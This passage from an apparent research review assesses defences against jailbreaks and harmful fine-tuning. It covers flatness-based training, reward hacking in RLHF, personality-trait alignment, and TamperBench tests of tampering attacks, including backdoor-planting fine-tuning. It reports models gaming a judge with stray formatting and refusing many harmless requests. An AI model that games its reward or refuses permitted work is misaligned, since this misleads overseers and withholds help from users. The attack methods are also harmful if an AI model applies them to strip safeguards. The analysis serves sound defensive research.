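| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO on filtered data | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| DPO on filtered data with logits-SAM | 93.2% | 87.7% |

The filter, Razin and colleagues' CHES method, removes the half of the pairs most likely to cause displacement. These percentages match a test set of 65 requests, so logits-SAM added three refusals to plain DPO and six to the filtered version. Results on the larger training set were in the same direction, and fixing displacement plausibly helps safety training. However, the experiment did not involve an attacker, and the filter alone had a larger effect than the perturbation alone.

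### Flat rewards and exploitable errors

In RLHF the loss comes from a reward model, and the policy can learn to exploit that model's mistakes, so that its score goes up while its answers get worse. This is called reward hacking, and the usual precaution is a KL penalty. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* proved in 2021 that a policy trained with a penalty of this general kind is also the best policy for a reward altered by an adversary, who tries to make the achievable score as low as possible but is penalized for each alteration.

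Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, applied SAM to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train simulated robots. During training, an adversary perturbed the policy's weights to lower the expected reward. In a simple navigation task, ordinary PPO learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap between two obstacles. The policy trained with SAM stayed farther from the obstacles, because it had to earn a good reward even when its weights changed slightly and so could not depend on following an exact path.

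Lee and Yoon connect the two kinds of robustness mathematically. A weight change ε moves the policy's average action by about Jε, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the action with respect to the weights. A policy whose reward stays constant for every weight change up to size E should therefore tolerate changed actions too, up to a size Δ with

$$\Delta \le \|J\|\,E + O(E^2)$$

The formula gives an upper bound on the tolerated change, so it doesn't guarantee any minimum robustness. A guarantee would have to use the direction in which weight changes move the action least.

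The simulation results are clearer. When random noise was added to a running robot's actions, its score fell from 4,758 to 1,469 under ordinary PPO and from 6,523 to 4,949 under the perturbed version. Lee and Yoon also added noise to the rewards during training. The same robot's score then fell from 4,820 to 3,688 with PPO and from 6,530 to 5,990 with perturbations. This is the closest their experiments come to a faulty reward model, but the resemblance is weak because random noise averages out, while a reward model repeats the same mistakes and a policy can learn to exploit them.

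Image generators provide a test with real reward models. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which small changes to an image produce a large change in the score. They train the generator on the lowest reward found near each image instead of the reward of the image itself:

$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} r(x+\delta)\approx r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right)$$

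They also perturb the generator's weights in the same worst-case way, but leave the reward model unchanged. On one of their two benchmarks, ordinary training with one method, AlignProp, raised the reward it was optimizing from 23.6 to 24.9 but lowered a second, independent preference score from 20.55 to 20.21, a mild case of reward hacking. With the perturbations, the two scores reached 32.0 and 21.53.

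Over one training run, the reward's sharpness correlated at −0.80 with that second score and −0.67 with a third. Anything that drifts steadily during training would correlate similarly, so these figures are weak evidence of a causal link. The quality measures are themselves reward models, and the human check had only 17 raters. The image half of the method has no direct counterpart for text.

### Language models trained on imperfect rewards

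The main language-model evidence comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They penalize the squared length of the policy gradient, using much the same displaced-weights approximation as Zhao and colleagues, but with a loss supplied by a reward model. They can use the same sampled answers to compute the gradients at both the original and displaced weights, so the penalty adds little time. In their mathematics runs, it lengthened the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating answers took 7.4 seconds per step.

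Their argument for why it should work has a useful core. Assume that people's true ratings of two similar answers, at distance δ or less, never differ by more than Lδ. If the reward model's scores for such a pair differ by K, and K is larger than Lδ, the reward model must be wrong about them. When a fraction P of the pairs that the policy produces are like this, the reward model's excess Bradley–Terry loss is at least

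$$2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P$$

With K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 0.2, this comes to about 0.04. A policy in a flat region produces fewer such pairs, so it stays where the reward model is more accurate. The full proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise and a measure of distance between answers, and neither assumption fits text well.

The experiments support the idea better than the proof does. As Pythia-1B learned to summarize, its gradient norm, its sharpness and the reward model's error fell together late in each phase of training. On general instructions, with a language model judging the answers against reference replies, the win rates were:

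| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The most vivid case of hacking used school mathematics problems, with a small language model as the judge. Without any penalty, the 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to add stray brackets and invented formatting tags that fooled the judge, and its gradient norm rose just as the hacking began. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's true accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% after training without a penalty. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty.

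Ackermann and colleagues also tried periodically resetting the reference model to the current policy, which they found flattens the solution indirectly. In RLHF, this raised Pythia-1B's win rate on summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, but it didn't improve DPO (45.9% without resets, 45.5% with them). They suspect this is because DPO has no separate reward model whose sharp peaks the policy could exploit. If so, flattening may help RLHF for a reason that doesn't apply to DPO, and the RLHF results can't substitute for the missing evidence on ShaPO.

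Some errors in a reward model are smooth. If the model gives a little extra credit for each additional paragraph or compliment to the user, the reward rises gradually towards bad answers, and a gradient penalty does not specifically discourage them. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour regions that are flat but wrong, though they saw no case of it. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Replacing RL w Parameter Based Evolutionary Strategies* raised the broader doubt that reward hacking need not be more brittle than honest behaviour, since the reward does not mark it as a separate category. The rise in gradient norm partly answers this doubt, for hacks that consist of strange formatting. Flattery would be a harder test and more relevant to a model's values.

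This is limited evidence for RLHF as a whole. The largest model tested has 3 billion parameters, and the experiments measure answer quality and mathematical accuracy. Nobody seems to have tested whether a language model trained this way still refuses harmful requests after a jailbreak or harmful fine-tuning. It also seems that nobody has trained a language reward model under adversarial changes to its weights and then used it for safety training. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies SAM to reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, but it studies reasoning. It claims to be the first use of SAM after pretraining, although ShaPO and logits-SAM came earlier.

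### Rescaling the weights

Sharpness depends partly on which of many equivalent sets of weights a model uses, as Laurent Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017, but all of these methods treat it as a property of the model itself. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Only the product affects the output, so the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same network. If the loss changes at rate c with the product, its gradient is c(w₂, w₁), which has length 1.4c at the first point and 10c at the second. A perturbation of the same radius can therefore raise the loss about seven times as much at the second point, even though the network behaves identically. Different weights can also give the same large model, for example in the pairs of small matrices that LoRA multiplies together.

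The objection applies to a result that Yang and colleagues offer as support for ShaPO. On LLaMA-3-8B, the highest curvature along the safety neurons was 25.2 before training, 15.0 after DPO, 9.5 after Dr.DPO and 6.2 after ShaPO, while win rates rose in the same order. Rescaling could in principle produce such a drop without changing behaviour, but it probably didn't here, since all four models share the same starting weights and the learning rate was tiny. Even so, the three training methods use different loss functions, so we can't conclude from these results that flatness caused the improvement.

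Sharpness depends on the scale of the weights, but so does fine-tuning, so this dependence isn't obviously a flaw when the concern is harmful fine-tuning. One gradient step with the same learning rate changes the product w₁w₂ about 50 times as much at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1). A company that keeps the weights on its own servers also controls how they are scaled, so it is reasonable to reduce sharpness at the actual weights. But someone who downloads the model can rescale it first or raise the learning rate, and a fixed perturbation radius then provides no guarantee.

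Another reply is to measure sharpness in a way that rescaling can't alter, such as multiplying each weight by its own gradient. In the two-weight example, this product is c for both weights at either point. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) applied measures designed to be unaffected by this kind of rescaling to many image classifiers. Models trained with SAM, weight decay or augmented data were often sharper than models trained without them, yet more accurate and better calibrated. So SAM can help without producing a flatter model, and a low sharpness score is poor evidence that it has helped.

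Some functions may need sharp solutions because they draw tight boundaries between similar inputs. Refusal may be one of them. A model has to distinguish a question about killing a computer process from one about killing a person, and a model that is too smooth might refuse both.

Even a well-chosen measure can fail when it is approximated to save computation. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, showed this for a popular approximation of one of the invariant measures. Adding the same vector to every row of a classifier's output layer shifts all the logits equally and leaves every prediction unchanged, yet it can make the approximation arbitrarily large. Opazo also found an error in a robustness guarantee based on this approximation. The guarantee assumed that the gradient is zero at the end of training, which is true on average but not for individual examples. In one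 small counterexample, the loss rose over 210 times as much as the guarantee allowed. Yang and colleagues make a similar assumption in their formula for a safe amount of weight change, so the formula can't be relied on for individual prompts.

A different way out is to stop measuring distance in weights. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trains a model so that its reward stays high for every model whose answers are distributed similarly, with the KL divergence as the measure of similarity. The aim is explicitly to survive later fine-tuning. In its standard form, this kind of worst case replaces the average reward with

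$$-\tau\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-R/\tau}\big]$$

which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. With τ = 0.25, a model that always earns 0.5 scores 0.5, while one that earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise scores only 0.17, although their averages are equal. Rescaling the weights has no effect on this quantity, because it depends only on the answers. Harmful fine-tuning can still move a model's answers outside any neighbourhood that the training covered.

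## Perturbing personality traits instead of refusals

A model trained on thousands of refusals may have learned little except how to refuse. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) removed harmful requests from the training data. They trained models to describe themselves as responsible and considerate while an adversary pushed the models' hidden activations towards the opposite answer, then measured whether the models had become harder to jailbreak. If this training protects a model against harms absent from its training data, the model may have learned something closer to a value.

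### Training on 66 statements

Latent Personality Alignment (LPA) trains a model to agree or disagree with 66 statements from a public collection of personality questionnaires. The model learns to agree with the 45 that express conscientiousness, agreeableness or emotional stability, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with the other 21, which express flattery, malice or a tendency to make things up. The adversary works as in targeted latent adversarial training, but it pushes the model toward the wrong reply to a statement instead of a harmful answer. The perturbed loss is supervised and uses one fixed reply per statement, not preference pairs.

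Training takes 5 to 10 minutes. Le and colleagues estimate that latent adversarial training on refusals uses about 154,500 examples and takes 45 to 90 minutes, while continuous adversarial training (CAT) uses about 200,500 examples and takes 5 to 11 hours. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench requests, followed by two measures of usefulness. TAP, like PAIR, uses another model to rewrite the prompt.

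| Model | Training | Direct request | GCG | PAIR | TAP | School mathematics | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none | 17% | 27% | 25% | 26% | 75.4% | 99% |
| | latent adversarial | 0% | 0% | 2% | 6% | 45.8% | 92% |
| | CAT | 1% | 1% | 26% | 19% | 67.7% | 92% |
| | LPA | 5% | 0% | 3% | 6% | 73.7% | 99% |
| Llama-2-7B | none | 3% | 40% | 15% | 21% | 24.4% | 78% |
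| | latent adversarial | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7.7% | 13% |
| | CAT | 9% | 16% | 37% | 34% | 22.4% | 67% |
| | LPA | 3% | 34% | 11% | 20% | 24.3% | 79% |

On Llama-3-8B, LPA protected almost as well as latent adversarial training on refusals and harmed mathematical performance far less. The model's MMLU score fell from 63.0% to 61.4%, and its MT-Bench rating fell from 7.9 to 7.3 out of 10. On Llama-2-7B, LPA changed very little. A more aggressive setting cut GCG's success rate on that model to 16%, but the model then answered only 60% of harmless requests.

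Le and colleagues chose these models by searching over many settings and keeping the one with the lowest attack success among those that lost at most 2% on MMLU. Harmful requests therefore influenced which model they kept, though not its training, so the attack success rates are probably somewhat too low.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth et al., 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, dropped the desirable statements. It trained models only on undesirable ones, such as "I insult people", always with the reply "I do not agree with this statement". On Qwen3-8B, 30 training steps brought most of the six attack success rates to or near zero, with little loss on standard benchmarks. The same perturbation settings also worked on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

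### The argument from unmentioned harms

Le and colleagues think of a language model as a mixture of many characters learned from text, where ordinary safety training makes one character more likely and a jailbreak brings out another. If training under perturbation makes a responsible character hard to displace, the model should refuse harmful requests even on subjects that the training never covered. As evidence, they report that the share of harmful requests Llama-3-8B handled wrongly fell from 6.9% to 2.6% across six other collections.

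Research on emergent misalignment makes this kind of spread more plausible. Fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make a model give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution. Training on narrow examples of good behaviour might generalize in the same way.

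Some evidence also links traits to safety. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) found that lowering a model's conscientiousness lowered its scores on several safety benchmarks, though its MMLU score fell too. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) reports that traits named in the system prompt change how safely a model responds to the same request.

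The weak point in the argument is that harmful content was missing only from the last few minutes of training. All the models had already been through instruction training, and the Llama and Qwen models had also had extensive safety training, so the 66 statements may simply have strengthened existing refusals. Merzouk and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B because it starts out much less safe. Eight steps of training cut GCG's success rate on it from 78% to 3% and AutoDAN's from 81% to 1%, so LPA doesn't need a heavily safety-trained model.

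But plain harmful requests to that model still worked 33% of the time, down from 79%, so an attacker would succeed more often by asking directly than by using GCG. That would be odd in a model that cared about consequences, because disguising a request doesn't make it more harmful. The pattern looks more like the results of continuous adversarial training, which also stopped GCG and AutoDAN more reliably than PAIR. PAIR still succeeded against this model 25% of the time.

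### Caution or a habit of disagreeing

LPA might also work by making models more cautious about everything. Merzouk and colleagues tested this on 1,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them, the LPA version refused 66%, and a version given latent adversarial training on refusals refused 99%. They conclude that greater reluctance can't explain the whole effect, which seems right for this model. But LPA's increase in refusals is still substantial, equal to more than a quarter of the requests that the original model answered.

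The earlier recipe did much worse on the same benchmark. Le and colleagues' LPA model refused 97.3% of the harmless requests, against 99.6% for latent adversarial training. Refusing that many harmless requests means the model barely distinguishes them from harmful ones, though Le and colleagues describe the result as better calibration. They don't report the original model's refusal rate, so it is unclear how much of the over-refusal was caused by LPA.

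Both papers also changed the content of the statements. Le and colleagues reversed the replies, so that the model learned to endorse the bad traits and reject the good ones. On Llama-3-8B, this removed most of the benefit. GCG attacks succeeded 20% of the time, and TAP attacks succeeded 38% of the time, which is worse than the original model's 26% for TAP. They conclude that the traits matter as well as the training procedure.

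In the follow-up on Qwen3-8B, however, training on reversed replies, randomly shuffled replies or traits unrelated to safety, such as artistic interests, could also lower the success rate of direct requests to 5%. But by then these models had lost much of their general knowledge. The disagreement-only version kept about 19% more of its score on a short form of MMLU than any alternative. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned, because training it to call itself cruel can also produce one.

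A model trained on a mixture of good and bad statements also lost knowledge, even though all the replies were correct. The best version gave the same negative reply to all its statements, so it may have learned a general habit of declining. A useful control would train a model to disagree with neutral statements, such as "I like visiting museums", but neither paper reports one. Merzouk and colleagues suggest comparing the direction in activation space behind disagreement with the one behind refusal.

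They ruled out one simple explanation. Their training prompt included a sentence that told the model it could refuse to answer and gave it the words of a refusal. When they removed that sentence, the success rate of direct requests stayed at 4%.

### No test without the perturbation

Neither paper includes a model trained on the statements without an adversary, so the perturbation's contribution is unknown. Merzouk and colleagues varied the perturbation's radius and found that attack success fell as the radius grew, with little further drop beyond 1. They used a radius of 6. This suggests that the perturbation has some effect, but they don't report results for a radius of zero or for random perturbations of the same length.

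The missing test matters because ordinary fine-tuning on the right conversations can have a large effect. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned four models on 1,431 conversations with no adversary and no safety labels. Empathetic conversations raised jailbreak success from 40% to 75% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 60% to 88% on Mistral-7B. Conversations with blunt, sceptical users lowered it to 36% on Qwen, to 43% on Mistral, and from 94% to 51% on Llama-3.1-8B. Some fine-tuning with a personality theme therefore makes a model safer without any perturbation, though some makes it less safe.

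The same results raise a concern about agreeableness, one of the traits LPA trains, because a warmer model may be easier to persuade. That could be one reason why disagreeing with bad traits worked better than agreeing with good ones, although Merzouk and colleagues did not predict the difference and offer no tested explanation.

### Self-descriptions and behaviour

LPA trains what a model says about itself, which poorly predicts how it behaves. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned questionnaire items into 2,262 realistic requests for advice and gave them to 25 models. All the models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most of the models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time on dilemmas that divided human judges.

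*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) compared 12 models' self-descriptions with their behaviour on tasks. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, which is about chance level. Telling a model to be agreeable strongly changed its questionnaire answers but had almost no effect on how often it gave in to a user's opinion.

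These studies used prompts and finished models, while LPA changes the weights and clearly does alter behaviour. But the two papers measure almost only whether a model complies with or refuses a request. They don't test whether a model trained for conscientiousness takes more care over a tedious job, or whether one trained against flattery tells a user that a business plan is bad. Their closest test is TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. On one version of it, LPA raised Llama-3-8B's score from 52.4% to 57.4%, but latent adversarial training on refusals raised it to 56.6%, so the gain probably has little to do with the traits.

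Taubenfeld and colleagues' advice scenarios would be a better test. *Open Character Training* (2025) offers another, which measures the traits a model reveals in its choices instead of asking about them. It trains 11 personas into three models, without an adversary, and finds them more robust than personas created by prompts or by steering activations. Either test would reveal more about an LPA model's dispositions than another jailbreak benchmark.

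### Two objectives that limit drift

A stable character should also survive further training on harmless data. Neither LPA paper tests this, but *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) measures how such training changes models under six objectives, none of which uses an adversary. Two of them, ORPO and KL regularization, kept the models' self-descriptions stable.

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, introduced odds ratio preference optimization to combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. They noticed that training only on preferred answers also makes rejected answers more likely, because the two kinds are written in similar ways. ORPO adds a small penalty to the supervised loss:

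$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y)=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{1-P(y\mid x)}$$

P is an average probability per token. If P is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.2 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.25, a ratio of 4, and the penalty before weighting is 0.22. If the two answers are equally likely, the penalty is 0.69. DPO needs a reference model to limit drift, while ORPO relies on the supervised term to keep the preferred answers likely.

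KL regularization adds the KL penalty from RLHF to ordinary fine-tuning, with the original model as the reference:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Suppose the original model gives two possible next words probabilities of 90% and 10%. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.012 for moving to 85% and 15% and 0.51 for moving to an even split, so it discourages large changes much more than small ones. The penalty applies to the training examples, so any effect on harmful requests is indirect.

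### Six objectives on harmless data

The other four objectives were supervised fine-tuning, DPO, conditional fine-tuning and inoculation prompting. Conditional fine-tuning marks examples as safe or unsafe with a control token, and inoculation prompting adds explicit instructions to misbehave to some training prompts. Vennemeyer and colleagues trained models with LoRA on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, using up to 800,000 tokens, and then tried five prompt-based jailbreaks on them. They measured persona drift by how often a model chose answers typical of Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy.

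The objectives were about equally vulnerable with 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, but differed at 200,000 to 400,000. As supervised fine-tuning and DPO made Llama-3.1-8B better at mathematics, they also made it easier to jailbreak, while ORPO kept attack success lowest. But at 800,000 tokens, ORPO reached only 60.0% accuracy with 8.7% attack success, while inoculation prompting reached 73.5% accuracy with 9.3% attack success. Persona drift appeared mainly from 400,000 tokens onwards. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting all increased it, while ORPO and KL regularization showed no significant change at any token budget.

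The evidence on drift is stronger than the evidence on jailbreaks. These are the average attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B over all training budgets:

| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
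| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| KL regularization | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |

Outside mathematics, the differences are well within the margins of error, which are nearly two points. In mathematics, ORPO does best and KL regularization does worst. Vennemeyer and colleagues say that KL regularization slowed the growth of vulnerability, but every run began from the same model, so this is hard to reconcile with KL regularization having the highest average vulnerability.

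ORPO also benefited from preference pairs whose rejected answers included unsafe ones, which were absent from the supervised fine-tuning data. DPO used such pairs too and still drifted, so the pairs alone can't explain ORPO's stability. However, the DPO formula in *Objective Matters* leaves out the reference model. If the code does the same, we can conclude little about standard DPO from the comparison.

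Even with these reservations, a simple penalty kept a model's answers about its own character steady through fairly long training. LPA would have to outperform this penalty to show that its adversary helps. The drift measure is a kind of questionnaire, so the doubts about self-descriptions also apply here.

For *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful medical advice, after which 19.75% of its open-ended answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Adding a KL penalty reduced this to 1.58%. The penalty also stopped the model from learning an arithmetic task with swapped symbol meanings, but the model could still learn to answer questions in Faroese.

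Unlike LPA, ORPO and the KL penalty act during the later fine-tuning, so whoever runs it has to choose to use them. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which misalignment returned after very little training without the penalty. ORPO's effect also depends on which answers its pairs favour. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), ORPO with reversed preferences was the most effective of six fine-tuning methods at making models unsafe.

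## Testing the defended models under many tampering attacks: TamperBench

The groups that proposed these defences also ran most of the tests, and each chose its own attacks, data and judge. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench, a public toolkit, to test several of the defences against the same attacks. Tampering here means any change to a model's weights or internal vectors that could weaken its safeguards. The 2026 version, presented at the KDD conference on data mining, covers 21 models with published weights. None of its attacks searches for hostile text, so the results are much more informative about harmful fine-tuning than about jailbreaks.

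### Results that cannot be compared

Nobody can rank T-Vaccine, TAR and latent adversarial training (LAT) from their own test results, because the tests measured different things. T-Vaccine's harmful score counts flagged answers after fine-tuning on partly harmful data, while TAR's refusal test counts successful jailbreaks after fine-tuning on purely harmful data. LAT's fine-tuning test measured hazardous knowledge instead of refusals. The measures of usefulness also differed, with accuracy on the user's task for T-Vaccine, MT-Bench for TAR and mainly MMLU for LAT.

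Hossain and colleagues found that the version of TAR in T-Vaccine's public code simulates one training step instead of 64, so a researcher who uses it as a baseline is testing a much cruder defence under the same name.

Defences usually perform worse when tested by outsiders than by their inventors. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best result they know of from outside testers is resistance to several hundred training steps. Part of that gap may come from the different units, since 10,000 examples at 16 per step make only 625 steps. They also report that methods that resist tampering for longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

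### Nine attacks and a search over settings

Five of TamperBench's nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmful answers with LoRA or by changing all the weights:

- Two use harmful answers in English, one with LoRA and one with all the weights.
- One uses a French translation of the same data.
- Two more are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which teaches the model to comply when a request comes in a particular form.

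A sixth attack also trains on harmful answers but plants a backdoor, so that the model complies when a trigger is present. Two more imitate an honest user by training on ordinary book text, again one with LoRA and one updating all the weights. The ninth doesn't change the weights. It optimizes vectors that go into the model alongside the prompt.

Each fine-tuning attack uses 1,350 examples. For every pair of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials, using a search algorithm that chose new settings based on earlier results. It varied the learning rate over a thousandfold range and the number of steps from 16 to 1,024, along with the prompt format and the size of the LoRA matrices. The embedding attack was too slow to search, so they ran it with fixed settings. The search matters because a defence can look strong at one learning rate and fail at another, as Vaccine did in *Antidote*.

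A judge model then gives each answer to a harmful request a StrongREJECT score:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}-2}{8}$$

Here "refused" is 1 if the model declines and 0 otherwise. The judge rates the answer from 1 to 5 on how specific it is and, separately, on how convincing it is. A refusal scores 0, and an answer rated 4 on both scores 0.75. A model's worst-case score is its highest average under any of the nine attacks.

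### Why the attacked model must stay capable

TamperBench's 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro accuracy is measured against the same model before the attack. The limit is needed because the judge rates how detailed and persuasive an answer looks, and a model that has lost its knowledge can still write detailed, persuasive answers that are wrong. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning had lost about 41 points of MMLU-Pro accuracy. In an earlier round of tests, one attacked ReFAT model's accuracy had fallen from 40% to zero.

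MMLU-Pro seems a reasonable stand-in for other abilities. Across 48 pairs of model and attack, changes in its score had rank correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 with changes in mathematics, programming and conversation performance. But the score is noisy. The benchmark uses 140 questions, so at 45% accuracy the standard error is about four points, and some attacks will fall on the wrong side of the limit by chance.

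The limit also favours defences that cause the model's capability to collapse under fine-tuning. Because it compares each defended model with itself, it doesn't count capability that the defence had already destroyed.

### Released defences

All 21 models reached a worst-case score above 0.74. They include five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all using weights released by the defences' inventors. The five defences are LAT, ReFAT, TAR, representation rerouting (also known as circuit breaking) and Triplet, which builds on representation rerouting by pushing the activations of harmful and harmless requests apart. Only TAR's refusal version uses a preference loss, computing the DPO loss at the attacked weights. LAT and ReFAT apply their perturbations during supervised refusal training.

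On the refusal part of the score, most of these defences did little better than no defence. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the undefended model still refused 10% of harmful requests, while models defended with LAT, ReFAT, circuit breaking and Triplet refused about 9% to 13%. LAT and ReFAT had made refusals much harder to bypass with prompts, but not noticeably harder to remove by training.

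TAR refused 38%, so simulating the attack during training seems to make refusals more durable. With a second, smaller judge, its average score over malicious attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. But an attacker would use the best attack instead of the average one, and TAR lowered the worst-case score by only 0.12.

TAR also damaged the model's capabilities so much that few developers would release it. Before any attack, its MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 0.18, against 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of the loss came from formatting, because 22% of the model's answers did not give the letter of an option as instructed. When a language model graded the answers by their content, accuracy rose to 0.24, still far below the other defences' 0.40 or more.

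Such comparisons depend heavily on the strength of the attacks. In the earlier round, when the LoRA attack used 64 harmful examples, Triplet's average score over malicious attacks was 0.25 below the undefended model's. In the later round, with 1,350 examples and longer training, the gap was 0.06 when scored by the smaller judge. Other details also changed between the rounds, so the extra training may not explain the whole difference.

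Ordinary post-training had just as little lasting effect on Llama. After the malicious attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the base model, which never had Meta's safety training, both refused 10% of requests. The instruction-tuned model's harmful answers were slightly more specific and convincing, probably because it was better at following instructions of any kind. By contrast, the post-trained Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters refused more often after the attacks than its base version (15% versus 9%), although the difference almost disappeared at 8 billion parameters.

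### Defences trained from scratch

Hossain and colleagues also trained some defences themselves. Booster's worst-case score stayed within 0.04 of the undefended baseline on two models. T-Vaccine left harmfulness high and removed most of Llama-3-8B's capability. The model's MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from about 0.4 to 0.08, which is no better than guessing on questions with up to ten options. The model often copied a worked example from the prompt or stopped before giving an answer. Without worked examples, it scored 0.07 and refused too many harmless questions.

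The T-Vaccine paper measured usefulness only after fine-tuning on the user's task, which could easily have hidden this collapse. The perturbation may not have caused it. Another defence, which rewrites the training data, led to a similar collapse, but so did plain supervised training on the same data without the rewriting. There was no such control for T-Vaccine.

These failures are unlikely to come from faulty reproductions of the defences, because both defences worked under milder conditions. On Llama-2-7B, Booster cut the StrongREJECT score after one LoRA attack from 0.18 to 0.03. When 10% of the user's data was harmful, T-Vaccine's harmful score was 7, better than the 15 that Liu and colleagues had reported.

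### Success against a weak attack

In a further experiment, Hossain and colleagues made the defences' task easier by limiting the attacker to 64 training steps and making only 2% of the data harmful. If each step used 16 examples, as in the other attacks, the attacker trained on about 1,000 examples, about 20 of them harmful. The researchers also tuned Booster's settings over 30 trials. On Qwen3-8B, the undefended model scored 0.56 after the attack and the tuned Booster model scored 0.07.

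This is a large effect, and the undefended model's score shows that the attack worked without the defense. Booster simulates only one step of an attack, so it should help while the weights are still close to where alignment left them, and help less as the attacker moves them further away. The contrast with the full-strength results fits this, but doesn't isolate the cause, because the weak attack also used far fewer harmful examples and the defender had tuned Booster for it.

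The tuning gave the defender an advantage that would be hard to get in practice. Each trial tested Booster against the same attack, the weak one that had worked best on the undefended model. Booster is also very sensitive to its settings, so a company that tuned it against the wrong attack might benefit much less.

### Fine-tuning services and released weights

The weak attack resembles what a customer could do through a fine-tuning service, where the company can cap the number of training steps. The company can also filter the finished model's answers, test the model before the customer gets access, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. There, a defence that holds for 64 steps is a useful extra layer. But many legitimate jobs need more steps than that, as Huang and colleagues' film-review task did.

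An attack can also be strong when only a small share of its training data is harmful. In the earlier round of TamperBench, jailbreak-tuning used 5,000 examples, 2% of them harmful, and was usually the most damaging attack. A service that allows larger fine-tuning jobs would therefore need protection against something closer to the full-strength test.

For released weights, the full-strength test is more realistic, but even that may be too mild, because an attacker can go beyond 1,024 steps or 40 trials. Users can switch off any filter that comes with the model, and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If a defence multiplied the necessary steps by ten, almost anyone could still afford the attack, unless harmful training data were hard to obtain.

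### Does resistance to tampering predict resistance to prompts?

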